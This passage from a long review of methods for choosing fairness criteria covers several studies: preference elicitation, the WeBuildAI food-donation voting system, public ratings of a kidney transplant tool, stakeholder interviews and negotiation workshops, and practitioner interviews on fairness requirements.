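| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 35 | 0 | 140 |

The software presents four questions, each comparing two neighbouring rows. A person with these priorities prefers 0.25 to 0, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. The best threshold must therefore lie between 0 and 0.5, and the next four questions divide that interval in the same way. After five rounds, or 20 questions, the interval is about 0.03 wide and the search stops, in this case near 0.2.

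Ali and colleagues tested this on ten people in their twenties. All ten knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could confidently put a number on how much worse. The learned weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers to 15 further questions. Ali and colleagues did not compare the weights with a simpler method, so it is hard to tell how good those predictions are.

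Participants in that study did not weigh gaps between groups. Hiranandani and colleagues tested the full method, but on simulated respondents, and it closely recovered their weights. They assume that a respondent answers wrongly only when two classifiers are almost equally good, but real people also make mistakes when they are tired or misread a chart. The number of questions is another obstacle. At the precision they used, their formula implies several hundred questions for two groups and yes-or-no decisions, and tens of thousands for five groups and five possible outcomes.

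### Voting on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

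Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last delivery. Software then used the answers to build a model that estimated how much weight the participant gave to each fact. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who compared their rule with the learned model, ten thought the model represented them better and five preferred their rule. One of the five ran a shelter and food pantry. The model predicted 90% of his answers and his rule only 76%, but he believed that a policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case decisions.

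For each new donation, the 23 participants' models rank all the eligible organisations. A voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. The participants thought some groups should have more influence than others, and on average gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The software shows the top 12 organisations to a member of staff, who makes the decision.

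Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, the algorithm's allocations scored 42 and the staff's scored 68. The median poverty rate where the food went rose from 18.3% under the staff to 21.6% under the algorithm, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing recipients at random was more even still, at 32, so much of the gain in evenness may come from departing from the staff's habits. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values mattered. The simulation included only some of the practical constraints the staff had faced.

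### Rating a transplant tool

*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool that US surgeons use when they receive a kidney offer. The tool predicts how long the patient would wait for another good kidney and how likely the patient is to die first. The researchers recruited 85 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Participants looked at ten donors with ten possible recipients each, and rated how fairly the tool treated patients by age, gender and race. The researchers used ratings from 75 of the participants to estimate how much weight the public gives to three notions of fairness.

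Independence resembles demographic parity and requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. Separation, like equalized odds, requires the same distribution in each group among patients for whom surgeons made the same decision. Sufficiency resembles predictive parity and requires surgeons to accept kidneys equally often in each group for patients with the same prediction.

| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Estimated public rating, from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair) |
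|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 7 |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 7 |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 1 |

These ratings are the model's estimates, not averages of people's answers. The weights are also hard to interpret, because the published formula rescales the three gaps against each other. The largest gap always becomes 0 and the smallest 1, whether the gaps are trivial or severe. The formula then treats 0 as fair, which seems backwards because 0 marks the largest gap.

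Both favoured notions use surgeons' decisions in place of patients' true outcomes. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, 2024), an earlier study of a different kidney tool, warned that this substitution ignores surgeons' own biases.

Telukunta and colleagues consider the tool's use of age medically justified, because age strongly predicts survival. They responded to the poor rating for age by advising the organisation that runs the tool to explain this to the public, and did not recommend changing the tool. They may be right, but the public has little say over the criterion if researchers treat unwelcome judgments as misunderstandings.

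### Using damages from court cases

*Legally grounded fairness objectives* proposes taking weights from judgments that courts have already made. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* defines the cost of a system as the damages it could expect to pay:

expected damages = Σₘ P(m) Σₓ C(ŷₓ, yₓᵐ)

P(m) is the probability that a court would apply metric m, ŷₓ is the system's decision about person x, yₓᵐ is the decision under that metric, and C is the award if the two differ. Suppose a lawyer thinks a court is 60% likely to apply equal opportunity and 40% likely to apply demographic parity, and would award $5,000 for each wrong decision. A system with 10 wrong decisions by the first metric and 30 by the second has expected damages of $90,000. A system with 20 and 10 respectively has expected damages of $80,000, so the method ranks it higher, although it makes more wrong decisions by the metric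 the court is more likely to apply.

In a test on COMPAS data, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.236 to 0.029 and the equalized odds gap from 0.162 to 0.033, but the sufficiency gap grew from 0.062 to 0.154 and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.7%. The method produced these results by using a different cut-off for each racial group, 0.54 and 0.41. Although it is meant to minimise damages, using it could lead to a lawsuit, because a US employer that used different cut-offs by race for test scores would break the law.

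The proposal's main defence is that courts, though biased, are probably less biased than a technical team that is accountable to nobody. But courts rarely name a metric, so lawyers would have to guess the probabilities. Awards cover only people who knew of the harm and could afford to sue. Where damages depend on lost earnings, the method would rate the same mistake as less serious when it affects a low-paid worker.

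### What happens to minority views

Most of these methods have to combine answers from people who disagree. In the framework of Jung and colleagues, the weights wᵢⱼ do this. Suppose that ten stakeholders now judge the four loan applicants, with γ at zero and η at 0.025. Nine want the bank to treat Ana and Ben alike, and two want it to treat Dan at least as well as Cara. The four pairs give eight ordered pairs, so the weighted excesses may total at most 0.2. Breaking either constraint completely would improve accuracy by the same amount, but breaking the first would add 0.9 to this total and breaking the second would add 0.2. The learner therefore approves Cara, refuses Dan, and keeps Ana and Ben exactly equal.

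The majority gets everything it asked for and the two dissenters get nothing. The dissenters may be the only panel members from Group B, and the only ones who know why Dan's record looks worse than it is. A designer could give each group of stakeholders its own limit. If the two dissenters had their own η of 0.025, the gap between Cara's and Dan's chances could be at most 0.2.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. The food charity's participants disagreed about whether to favour large or small organisations, and an average of their models could give size almost no weight, which few of them wanted. In a simulation by Telukunta and colleagues, participants were split equally among three notions of fairness, and the algorithm's results varied from run to run. A single run would not have revealed that the participants had no shared preference.

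The Borda rule can help a minority. If six people rank three options X, Y, Z and four rank them Y, Z, X, then X gets 12 points, Y gets 14 and Z gets 4, so Y wins even though most people rank X first. If the split is seven to three, X wins by 14 points to 13.

If the designer had left out Z, which nobody ranked first, X would have won the original vote by six to four. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options sometimes has this kind of dependence, unless it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference or lets one voter decide everything. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result without voting.

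Theorists often judge voting rules by total welfare. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) proves that the Borda rule maximises expected welfare if people's benefits are uniformly distributed, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much welfare the rule can lose when votes are noisy. But total welfare can be high even when a policy seriously harms some people. If 90 people each gain 1 and 10 people each lose 8, the total is still positive.

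Group weights can matter more than the voting rule. At the food charity, three staff members shared 46 votes and eight recipient organisations shared 24, so each staff member's model counted about five times as much as each recipient's. The participants, including donors and recipients, chose these weights because the staff knew the whole operation. The people who ate the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues relied on the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. All but one of the participants were white.

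### Bad answers and missing options

People don't always judge cases consistently. One volunteer at the charity noticed that she sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided when writing her rule that size should not matter. The model learned from another volunteer's answers predicted only 56% of her new answers, while the rule she wrote herself predicted 80%. The way people are asked can also change which factors they prioritise. A member of staff gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but more to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily work, and she chose the model based on pairs.

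The learner designed by Jung and colleagues does not flag contradictory answers. If stakeholders say that Ana should do at least as well as Ben, Ben at least as well as Cara, and Cara at least as well as Ana, the learner can satisfy them all by giving the three the same chance. A mistake in one answer can therefore look like a strong demand for equality. Asking some questions twice would help reveal such mistakes.

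A comparison also contains only the facts the designer includes. A stakeholder can't give credit for repaid informal loans if the applicant's profile leaves them out. Designers sometimes omit facts deliberately. Lee and colleagues hid the recipients' addresses and types because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and so bias the answers. They kept a person in charge of the final choice partly because staff know things that aren't in the software's data, such as which organisation makes peach pies.

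The form of the answer also limits what people can express. A participant in the transplant study could call the tool unfair, but the algorithm could explain that rating only as a mixture of three notions. Hiranandani and colleagues' formula adds up weighted errors and gaps, so it can't express the view that a gap above five points is unacceptable however much it reduces errors. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) explicitly divides the work between experts, who write the definition of fairness in a formal logic, and stakeholders, who fill in values through a questionnaire.

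These methods are therefore best for finding out which outcomes people care about, and how much. The designers still decide whom to ask and which facts about the context to show them. A refused applicant can't use any of these methods to contest a decision.

### From experiments to daily use

None of these studies used a learned criterion to make live decisions. Jung and colleagues left for later any work with people such as prison inmates, who were hard to reach. Surgeons have used the transplant tool since January 2023, but the public ratings were collected afterwards and played no part in its design. The food charity came closest. Its own staff and partners built the algorithm, and Lee and colleagues connected it to the charity's records system and planned a field trial next. *Current Projects*, an undated University of Texas at Austin web page, lists the framework as continuing research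 with a food rescue organisation on how to bring it to more communities, and gives no results from daily use.

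## Interviews and workshops with affected people and staff

People who only rate cases or compare pairs can't tell designers that something is missing. In Boston, designers proposed a tool for setting school start times that would cut bus costs and improve racial equity. They overlooked families with children at several schools, and low-paid parents with inflexible jobs would have found the new times especially hard to manage. The city never adopted the tool. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that affected people should help define fairness, and describes a way to interview them.

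### Parents and social workers on child protection

In August 2016, staff on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a program that gives each reported case a risk score, which they consider when deciding whether the county should investigate. Cheng and colleagues asked 12 people what would make such a tool fair. Four were parents and eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. The participants looked at artificial cases modelled on the county's data, and the researchers simplified the score to "high risk" or "low risk".

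In interviews of about 90 minutes, participants first compared 14 pairs of cases without seeing any predictions, and said which case, if either, should have priority. The researchers also asked about five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's gender. For each attribute, participants said whether a fair tool should ignore it, flag equal shares of each group as high risk (demographic parity), or have equal error rates across groups (equalized odds). They then examined the tool's predictions for individual cases and for any groups they chose. They thought aloud throughout, so the researchers also heard their reasons.

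| A fair tool should... | "Yes" answers for all five attributes, out of 60 | For race, out of 12 | For the child's age, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the attribute | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Flag equal shares of each group | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| Have equal error rates | 40 | 8 | 8 |

Equalized odds was the most popular, but the 40 answers in its favor came from only eight people, because everyone gave the same answer about it for all five attributes. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, eight supporters would be compatible with anything from 35% to 90% support in the population.

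The participants' reasons are more informative than their answers. One student supported equal error rates but did not want to achieve them by making the tool less accurate for any group. Another opposed them because she did not want that loss of accuracy. The two seem to have agreed, although one answered yes and the other no. Participants also understood the questions differently. Some considered whether equal rates would be enough to make a tool fair, others whether a fair tool must have them, and others whether anyone should impose them on a tool. An engineer who turns the answers into a criterion imposes equal rates on the tool, which some people who said yes may not have wanted.

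All 12 participants agreed on only one of the 14 pairs of cases, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When the cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five treated the cases equally. At least ten treated two cases equally when they differed only in the family's race, though only six had said that the tool should ignore race. A researcher who had asked about race in only one of these two ways could have misunderstood what participants thought about it.

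One student wanted the tool to give priority to families of colour, because a fair system should help the people who most need it. Yet critics of the child welfare system often cite the large share of black children among those it investigates and places in foster care. The student thought of a high-risk label as an offer of help, but a parent who has been through an investigation might see it as a threat. Which view is right affects whether a false alarm or a missed case is worse. Cheng and colleagues could not settle this through their interviews, because they decided on ethical grounds not to interview children or parents who had dealt with the county's system.

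### Negotiating a metric

Cheng and colleagues recorded disagreements but did not ask participants to resolve them. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tried a four-step process: explain, ask, review and negotiate. A researcher meets each participant alone, explains the fairness metrics with an interactive program, and asks for their three favourites, their tolerances and their reasons. Participants then meet in teams to review the metrics and negotiate a choice that everyone accepts.

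The researchers, most of them at the University of Glasgow, tested this on a credit-rating model with 18 people who had no background in AI. They offered eight metrics, and three of these got nearly all the first choices:

- Conditional statistical parity, with seven first choices, compares approval rates between groups among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job.
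- Counterfactual fairness, with six, changes an applicant's age, gender or foreign-worker status in the record and checks whether the prediction changes.
- Consistency, with five, checks whether the model gives an applicant the same prediction as the five most similar applicants.

Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Nobody put demographic parity first.

The counterfactual test here is much simpler than the one Kusner and colleagues proposed, because it has no causal model and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. A model that never uses gender passes automatically, even if it relies on something closely linked to gender. One participant noticed this kind of problem when changing an attribute made little difference to the predictions, although they could see a difference between age groups.

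The researchers put people with similar preferences into different teams, so that each team would have something to negotiate. They did not intervene in the discussions.

| Team | How it decided | What it agreed | First choices it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then a discussion when it split three against three | Conditional statistical parity first, with the counterfactual test for people who complain | Consistency and equal opportunity |
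| 2 | It required unanimity, and compromised after nobody changed their mind | Conditional statistical parity first, then both the counterfactual test and consistency | Equalized odds |
| 3 | A debate dominated by a few members | The counterfactual test first, then conditional statistical parity | Consistency |

All three teams focused conditional statistical parity on subgroups, such as young women, rather than on women or young people as a whole. Team 1 debated the conflict between individual and group fairness. One member objected that group metrics could favour a woman over a man with the same income. Another replied that choosing individual fairness would be selfish because it ignored inequality in society.

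Every team reached agreement by combining metrics, but none kept a metric that depends on whether people would repay, so the loan complaint can go undetected. Suppose that 100 employed people from each group apply to a bank, and that 60 in Group A and 80 in Group B would repay. If the bank approves 60 people in each group, all of whom would repay, it satisfies conditional statistical parity with employment as the condition. But it approves every reliable borrower in Group A and refuses a quarter of those in Group B, which is the kind of disparity that equal opportunity was designed to detect.

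Negotiation also produced different results from a vote. Luo and colleagues calculated that consistency would beat counterfactual fairness by 23 points to 21 if first, second and third choices earned three, two and one points. Yet two of the three teams dropped consistency. A member of Team 1 argued that it would be too hard to explain which applicants count as similar, so a metric's simplicity may have helped it get chosen. Attendance may also have affected the result in Team 3, where three members supported counterfactual fairness and two supported conditional statistical parity. The member who missed the meeting had ranked conditional statistical parity first.

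The teams negotiated metrics but not tolerances. In the individual sessions, people's tolerances for differences between groups had ranged from 0% to 30%, so a lender using any of these agreements would still need someone to choose a tolerance. Team 1's agreement has another weakness, because applicants who don't know they can complain would never get the second check.

### Choosing whom to protect and how strictly

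The Glasgow group's next study, *I think this is fair*, let people choose the attributes and tolerances as well as the metrics. Each of the 30 participants spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a prototype, which showed 200 loan applicants from a German dataset and a model's predictions about them. Participants chose which of the 20 attributes in the data mattered for fairness and ranked the ones they chose. They then gave each one a metric and a tolerance, and could describe their own metric if no existing one suited them. Finally, they could change the ranking.

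The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The other four thought fairness meant judging each applicant on ability to repay, and the researchers left them out because the study was about comparing outcomes. This made the results easier to compare, but a lender that wants to know what applicants consider fair should count those four as well.

AI experts who use this dataset usually check three attributes: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants chose six on average, and between them they chose every attribute except the size of the loan. Twenty-one people chose gender, 21 chose foreign-worker status and 20 chose age, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, 12 the number of dependants and 10 the purpose of the loan.

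Some of these choices reflect a concern other than discrimination. People without a telephone number are not obviously a group that needs protection. One participant called the telephone question "just nonsense" because the answer is no help in assessing the applicant. The lender could meet this objection by deleting the question, without calculating any metric. A lender that ignored dependants, however, might still disadvantage parents through their savings, so comparing outcomes would be worthwhile.

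Most participants chose a metric to suit each attribute. The counterfactual test was the most common choice for age and telephone, because people thought these facts should make no difference. Equalized odds, which covers people with good credit and people with bad credit, was the most common choice for foreign workers. Conditional statistical parity was one of the most common choices for dependants, and one participant explained that a bank should also look at a large family's salary or savings. These patterns come from only three to six people each, so they are better evidence of how people reason than of which metric a lender should use.

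None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity, the metric that best matched most people's choices in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. The Glasgow prototype described each metric's strengths and limitations before people chose, which probably explains some of the difference.

Participants' tolerances were strict, averaging 6% for the counterfactual test on age and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign-worker status. The researchers cite 10% and 20% as common limits among AI experts, but the 20% comes from the four-fifths rule, which limits a ratio of selection rates, so it isn't directly comparable. Participants' own tolerances aren't always comparable either, because in the counterfactual test 5% means that changing the attribute alters 5% of predictions, while in a group metric it means a gap of five percentage points.

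Participants also did not have to accept a less accurate model or fewer loans in return for being strict. Very low tolerances are hard to check with so little data. If the 200 applicants were split evenly between two groups with the same underlying approval rate of 70%, a gap of more than three percentage points would appear by chance more than half the time. The study gives good evidence that people want small gaps, but a lender would need far more records to show that it had met a tolerance of 3.2%.

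### From plain words to a formula

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, the Glasgow researchers asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. Most tried to imagine how the system might treat other people, but five started from their own disadvantages. One of these five believed a lender had once rejected them for being an immigrant.

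The researchers then explained eight existing metrics with illustrated cards, and participants used a prototype to turn their ideas into criteria. They could use an existing metric, combine several, build a new one from menus, or write rules about how the model uses its data. When participants couldn't express an idea in the prototype, a researcher helped structure it and wrote the code on the spot. The 18 participants created 47 criteria.

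| Kind of criterion | Number | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | The counterfactual test and demographic parity for gender |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 | A limit on the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model rejects |
| A rule about the process | 18 | 12 | Age and gender have no influence, and credit history has the most |

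Three participants proposed the limit on wrongful rejections, although none of the cards listed it. The limit does not compare groups. The three shared the concern of the participant in the bail experiment who objected to the error rate itself.

The participant called P6 shows how an idea became a formula. P6 worried that the model might be biased against women because of past discrimination. P6 did not mind if the model knew an applicant's gender, but thought that two people who were otherwise identical should get the same prediction. P6 then combined two metrics from the cards and required the model to satisfy both. With a tolerance t, the resulting criterion is

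(1/N) Σᵢ 1{p(xᵢ, female) = p(xᵢ, male)} ≥ 1 − t

and |P(good credit predicted | female) − P(good credit predicted | male)| ≤ t

Here xᵢ is everything in applicant i's record except gender, and p is the model's prediction. The expression 1{...} equals 1 if the prediction is the same for both genders and 0 otherwise. The first line therefore requires that changing the gender leaves nearly all of the N predictions unchanged. The second line is demographic parity.

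The first line follows closely from P6's words, but the second goes further. Suppose a model ignores gender and approves everyone with savings above a certain amount, and this includes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the approval rates differ by 15 points. The lender could close the gap by accepting lower savings from women, but then at least 15 of the 200 predictions would depend on gender, and the model would fail the first test at a tolerance of 5%. To pass both, the lender would have to look for other evidence that people can repay, or change its rule for everyone.

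That may be what P6 wanted, since past discrimination could have left women with smaller savings. But P6 chose demographic parity after the researchers explained it, so the second requirement may have come from the cards. The lender should show P6 an example like this and ask whether the criterion still seems right.

Researchers can also make mistakes when they write the formula. Another participant wanted equal treatment for foreign workers with bad credit who asked for short loans. The paper describes these as loans of up to one year, but its formula covers loans of up to 24 months. A participant who can't read the formula is unlikely to notice such a difference.

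Most participants seem to have understood the concepts by the end, scoring 89% on average on a ten-question test. Each spent about 95 minutes with a researcher, far longer than most people spend on an online survey.

### Indicators for a microlending site

Employees often have to choose a criterion on behalf of other people. Kiva is a US nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. Its software recommends loans to lenders and so affects which borrowers get money. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments.

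Each of the three workshops had two one-hour sessions. In one session, the employees considered which loans a new lender should see in search results, and in the other, which loans Kiva should recommend to existing lenders by email. They listed everything that might affect fairness, picked the three most important factors, and discussed how prioritising each would affect borrowers, lenders and the local organisations that arrange the loans.

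The researchers organised the results using organizational justice theory, which grew out of research on how employers treat workers. It distinguishes fair outcomes (distributive justice), a fair process (procedural justice) and respectful treatment (interactional justice). The researchers, not the employees, introduced the theory during the analysis because it fitted the themes they had already found.

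| Kind of justice | A dilemma the employees raised | Indicators the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment | Photographs help lenders to see borrowers as people, but a clear picture of a smiling face may win money for the wrong reason | Borrowers' characteristics, features of their photographs, and how much information lenders get |
| Fair process | Kiva can promote loans that need help, or let lenders choose for themselves | Time left to fund a loan, and the share of lenders who search rather than follow recommendations |
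| Fair outcomes | Funding rates are easy to count, but people may judge the same result differently | Lenders' risk compared with the benefit to borrowers, and people's own views of fairness |

One employee suggested that Kiva rotate loans so that each gets some time near the top of the page, as stallholders at farmers' markets take turns in the best places. An engineer could turn this into a criterion fairly easily, for example by requiring that every loan appear on the first page for at least six hours before it expires. Most of the indicators would be harder to turn into criteria, because nobody has said which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues intend the indicators to start discussions between departments, and plan to put them on a dashboard.

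The employees' favourite indicators included lender conversion, the number of people who become regular lenders. They reasoned that more lenders would mean more money for borrowers. This is plausible for borrowers as a whole, but a rise in conversion could hide harm to some of them. If Kiva showed lenders more of the borrowers with attractive photographs, the number of funded loans might rise from 900 to 930 in every 1,000, while the share of farmers whose loans were funded fell. Kiva would need to track funding rates for different kinds of borrowers alongside conversion.

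Researchers have also worked directly with the people whom a recommender system promotes or ignores. Smith, Satwani and colleagues held focus groups with social media creators and dating-app users, and drew on the participants' experience to design fairness metrics (*Recommend me?*, 2024, cited by Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues). In the Kiva workshops, by contrast, employees spoke for borrowers.

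### Small groups and missing people

Each study involved between nine and 30 people, too few to estimate what the public thinks. The researchers accept this and were mainly looking for the range of views and the reasons behind them, which small samples can reveal quite well. For example, if one affected person in ten has a particular concern, there is an 85% chance that at least one of 18 randomly chosen affected people will have it.

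The reply works only if the people with the concern could have been chosen to take part. The parents in the child protection study had not been through the county's system, so 100 more interviews with similar parents might not have revealed what an investigation is like. In *I think this is fair*, 29 of the 30 people recruited had a university degree, and about half had never applied for a loan. A lender that repeated the study should start with people it had refused loans.

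Researchers sometimes have good reasons for leaving people out. Questions about child abuse could distress a parent under investigation, who might also worry that the answers would affect the case. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues could not easily recruit lenders because of privacy rules, or borrowers because of distance and language. They suggest working through local organisations in future. Kiva's employees knew things that individual borrowers might not, such as how lenders react to different pages. But employees have an interest in the organisation's success, so Kiva should check their account of what borrowers want with the borrowers themselves.

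Another objection is that the Glasgow participants had nothing at stake, because none of them was waiting for a loan. The researchers avoided telling participants whether the model would approve them, because people tend to think a system is fairer when it favours them. This precaution is reasonable, but it also removes some of what makes affected people worth consulting. A lender could interview both people it had approved and people it had refused, and see where they agreed.

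Facilitators can also shape the answers. Cheng and colleagues chose the three kinds of group fairness that participants discussed, and the Glasgow researchers chose which metrics to explain and how to describe them. Participants still went beyond what they were given, as when three proposed a limit on wrongful rejections. Researchers could test how much the explanations mattered by showing the metrics to half the participants and comparing the two halves' criteria, but none of these studies did so.

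Interviews and workshops are good for finding out who might be affected and which outcomes they care about, including some that designers have missed. They can also supply facts about the context, such as how families manage the school run, though someone should check these before relying on them. They are weaker evidence for a particular tolerance, because few people take part and the tolerances they give vary widely.

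### Consultation without power

An organisation can consult people and still do what it had already planned. The participants in the child protection and credit studies had no power to change a system in use, and most of the questions presupposed that a system would exist. In her book *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks argues that tools like Allegheny County's collect too much of their data from poor families and are a fundamentally flawed way to improve child protection. Someone who agrees with her can't express that objection by choosing between equal error rates and demographic parity.

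Cheng and colleagues encouraged participants to say if they were uncomfortable with using an algorithm at all. They suggest that developers could use such comments when retraining the model, but retraining doesn't address an objection to having the model. They intend their interviews to supplement community engagement and independent evaluation, not replace them. They also point out that many child welfare agencies would consider it wrong to ignore data that might help protect a child. That is a serious argument for using a tool, but affected families should be able to hear and dispute it before the agency decides.

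Kiva's workshops involved people with more power, since the employees will help decide what the organisation does next, but the borrowers still had no say. A standing body such as Amsterdam's Participation Council can object to a whole system, which a participant in a single workshop can seldom do. Even without such a body, an agency could say before the first interview which decisions are still open, including whether to use the system, and later publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting participants' requests.

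## How development teams choose criteria

Even when an organisation listens to the people affected, someone on the development team has to choose a formula. In *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) asked 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, ten of them on social security, how their teams made such decisions.

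Developers had the most say. One two-person team discussed metrics with the municipality but then narrowed the list themselves. Managers often deferred to the developers. One said they "rely on the technical teams' judgment" about error rates and bias. Another had a technical background but sometimes couldn't understand the bias analysis.

The developers often knew little about how people would use their results. One developer couldn't get "a focused answer" about this from the municipality. Another worried that staff would trust the model blindly. How the results are used matters for the choice of metric, because a false alarm that leads to a letter does much less harm than one that leads to a fraud investigation.

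Interviewees mentioned developers 189 times and the people affected by the systems 22 times. These counts are only a rough guide to influence, since three interviewees were developers and none took part as an affected citizen. But several said that citizens should be more involved. One recalled that citizens had rejected a municipality's model and attributed this to a general dislike of technology, though the citizens may have understood the proposal and not wanted it.

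### From a concern to a written requirement

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. They left the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people who already cared about fairness.

One cited example of a badly written requirement is that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". It specifies no metric or tolerance, and a lender can hardly ignore applicants' finances. Few of the interviewees had a reliable way to write better requirements.

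| What interviewees described | People, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Deriving fairness requirements from problems they found in the data | 10 |
| Writing fairness concerns down as measurable goals | 3 |
| Defining fairness with experts or other stakeholders | 2 |
| Having no official record of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Having no technique for promoting fairness | 11 |
| Leaving fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |

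Ten people said they consulted stakeholders or experts when collecting requirements, but they mostly mentioned supervisors, colleagues and clients. Teams more often looked for gaps or imbalances in their data and tried to correct them. Checking the data can reveal that a group is missing, as when an engineer in Ecuador found that a model trained on American data made mistakes with black people. It helps less with the loan complaint, because the bank's data are already balanced, with 1,000 applicants from each group, and its approvals are still disputed.

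Only two or three interviewees used fairness metrics (the paper's tables give different numbers). Many relied on general measures of performance, and one said that a COVID-19 model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A model with 95% accuracy for one group and 75% for another, equally large group would pass that test.

A team could know the metrics and still not act on them. One data science manager, who used several with Fairlearn and had built fairness into planning templates, said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". Four interviewees treated fairness as a core value, and some of them would extend a deadline for it. Another six were willing to negotiate, including one who would deliver on time and tell the customer about unresolved fairness problems. A legal duty to set tolerances before testing, as in the draft European bias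 standard, might therefore achieve more than another toolkit.

### What a project can afford

Budgets can also determine what a system predicts. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024). One had worked with a bank on a fair credit model and wanted to build separate models for default within six months, within a year and so on. The bank couldn't afford to build and maintain them all. If it kept only the one-year model, it might refuse someone a six-month loan because of a default predicted for month nine, after the loan had ended.

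Fahimi and colleagues explain such choices with an idea from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories. Researchers pursue a problem when it is "doable", meaning that the experiment, the laboratory's resources and the demands of outsiders such as funders fit together. A fairness metric is doable in this sense because researchers can calculate it from an existing dataset, publish the result and give the method to a company.

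Studies with users are harder to fit into a project that lasts three to five years. One researcher tested an algorithm on colleagues instead of its intended users. Another sent PhD students to observe partner organisations for a few days, without formal training. These shortcuts were better than no contact, but testing on computer scientists is a poor substitute for testing on the people affected, such as refused loan applicants.

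*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) examines the same kind of compromise in recommender systems. The dissertation draws on five studies with over 100 people, including users, content providers, fairness experts, and practitioners at Kiva and Spotify. Smith calls it "pragmatic fairness" when teams start from business constraints and arrive at an imperfect but satisfactory evaluation. On this view, nobody can fully achieve fairness, so teams should aim for gradual improvement.

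For example, a music service could check whether listeners of different ages get equally good recommendations, and whether artists from different countries get a similar chance of being heard. If it has data only on listeners, it may reasonably start with them, but it should record that it left artists out for lack of data. Otherwise, a later team may assume that fairness to artists was never a concern.

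### When experts arrive late

In the Dutch projects, advisors provided ethical, technical or domain knowledge. Interviewees often described them as being involved at the evaluation stage, just before deployment, or when a project had been halted. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues got help earlier in the process. One met with the finance department to define requirements, and they agreed to exclude disability as an input. At another company, a regulatory officer prepared an ethics document that covered fairness.

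By the evaluation stage, the team has usually settled on the target variable. One Dutch advisor asked whether a "true positive" in fraud detection is "really a fraud" or someone who failed to fill in the forms properly.

In an invented example, a welfare agency has recorded 100 cases of misuse in each of two groups. In Group A, 80 were deliberate fraud and 20 were mistakes on a form. In Group B, 40 were fraud and 60 were mistakes. The agency's system flags 70% of the fraud cases and 70% of the mistakes in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But among people who had only made a mistake, it sends fraud investigators to 14 in Group A and 42 in Group B.

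A lawyer who joins at this point can ask for a different metric or a higher cut-off, but any metric that uses recorded misuse as the outcome will count those mistakes as misuse. To correct this, someone would have to separate fraud from mistakes in the old files and retrain the system. If the lawyer had joined when the team chose the target variable, the team could have separated the two before training. Even then, the files might not show what each claimant intended.

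### What has changed since 2018

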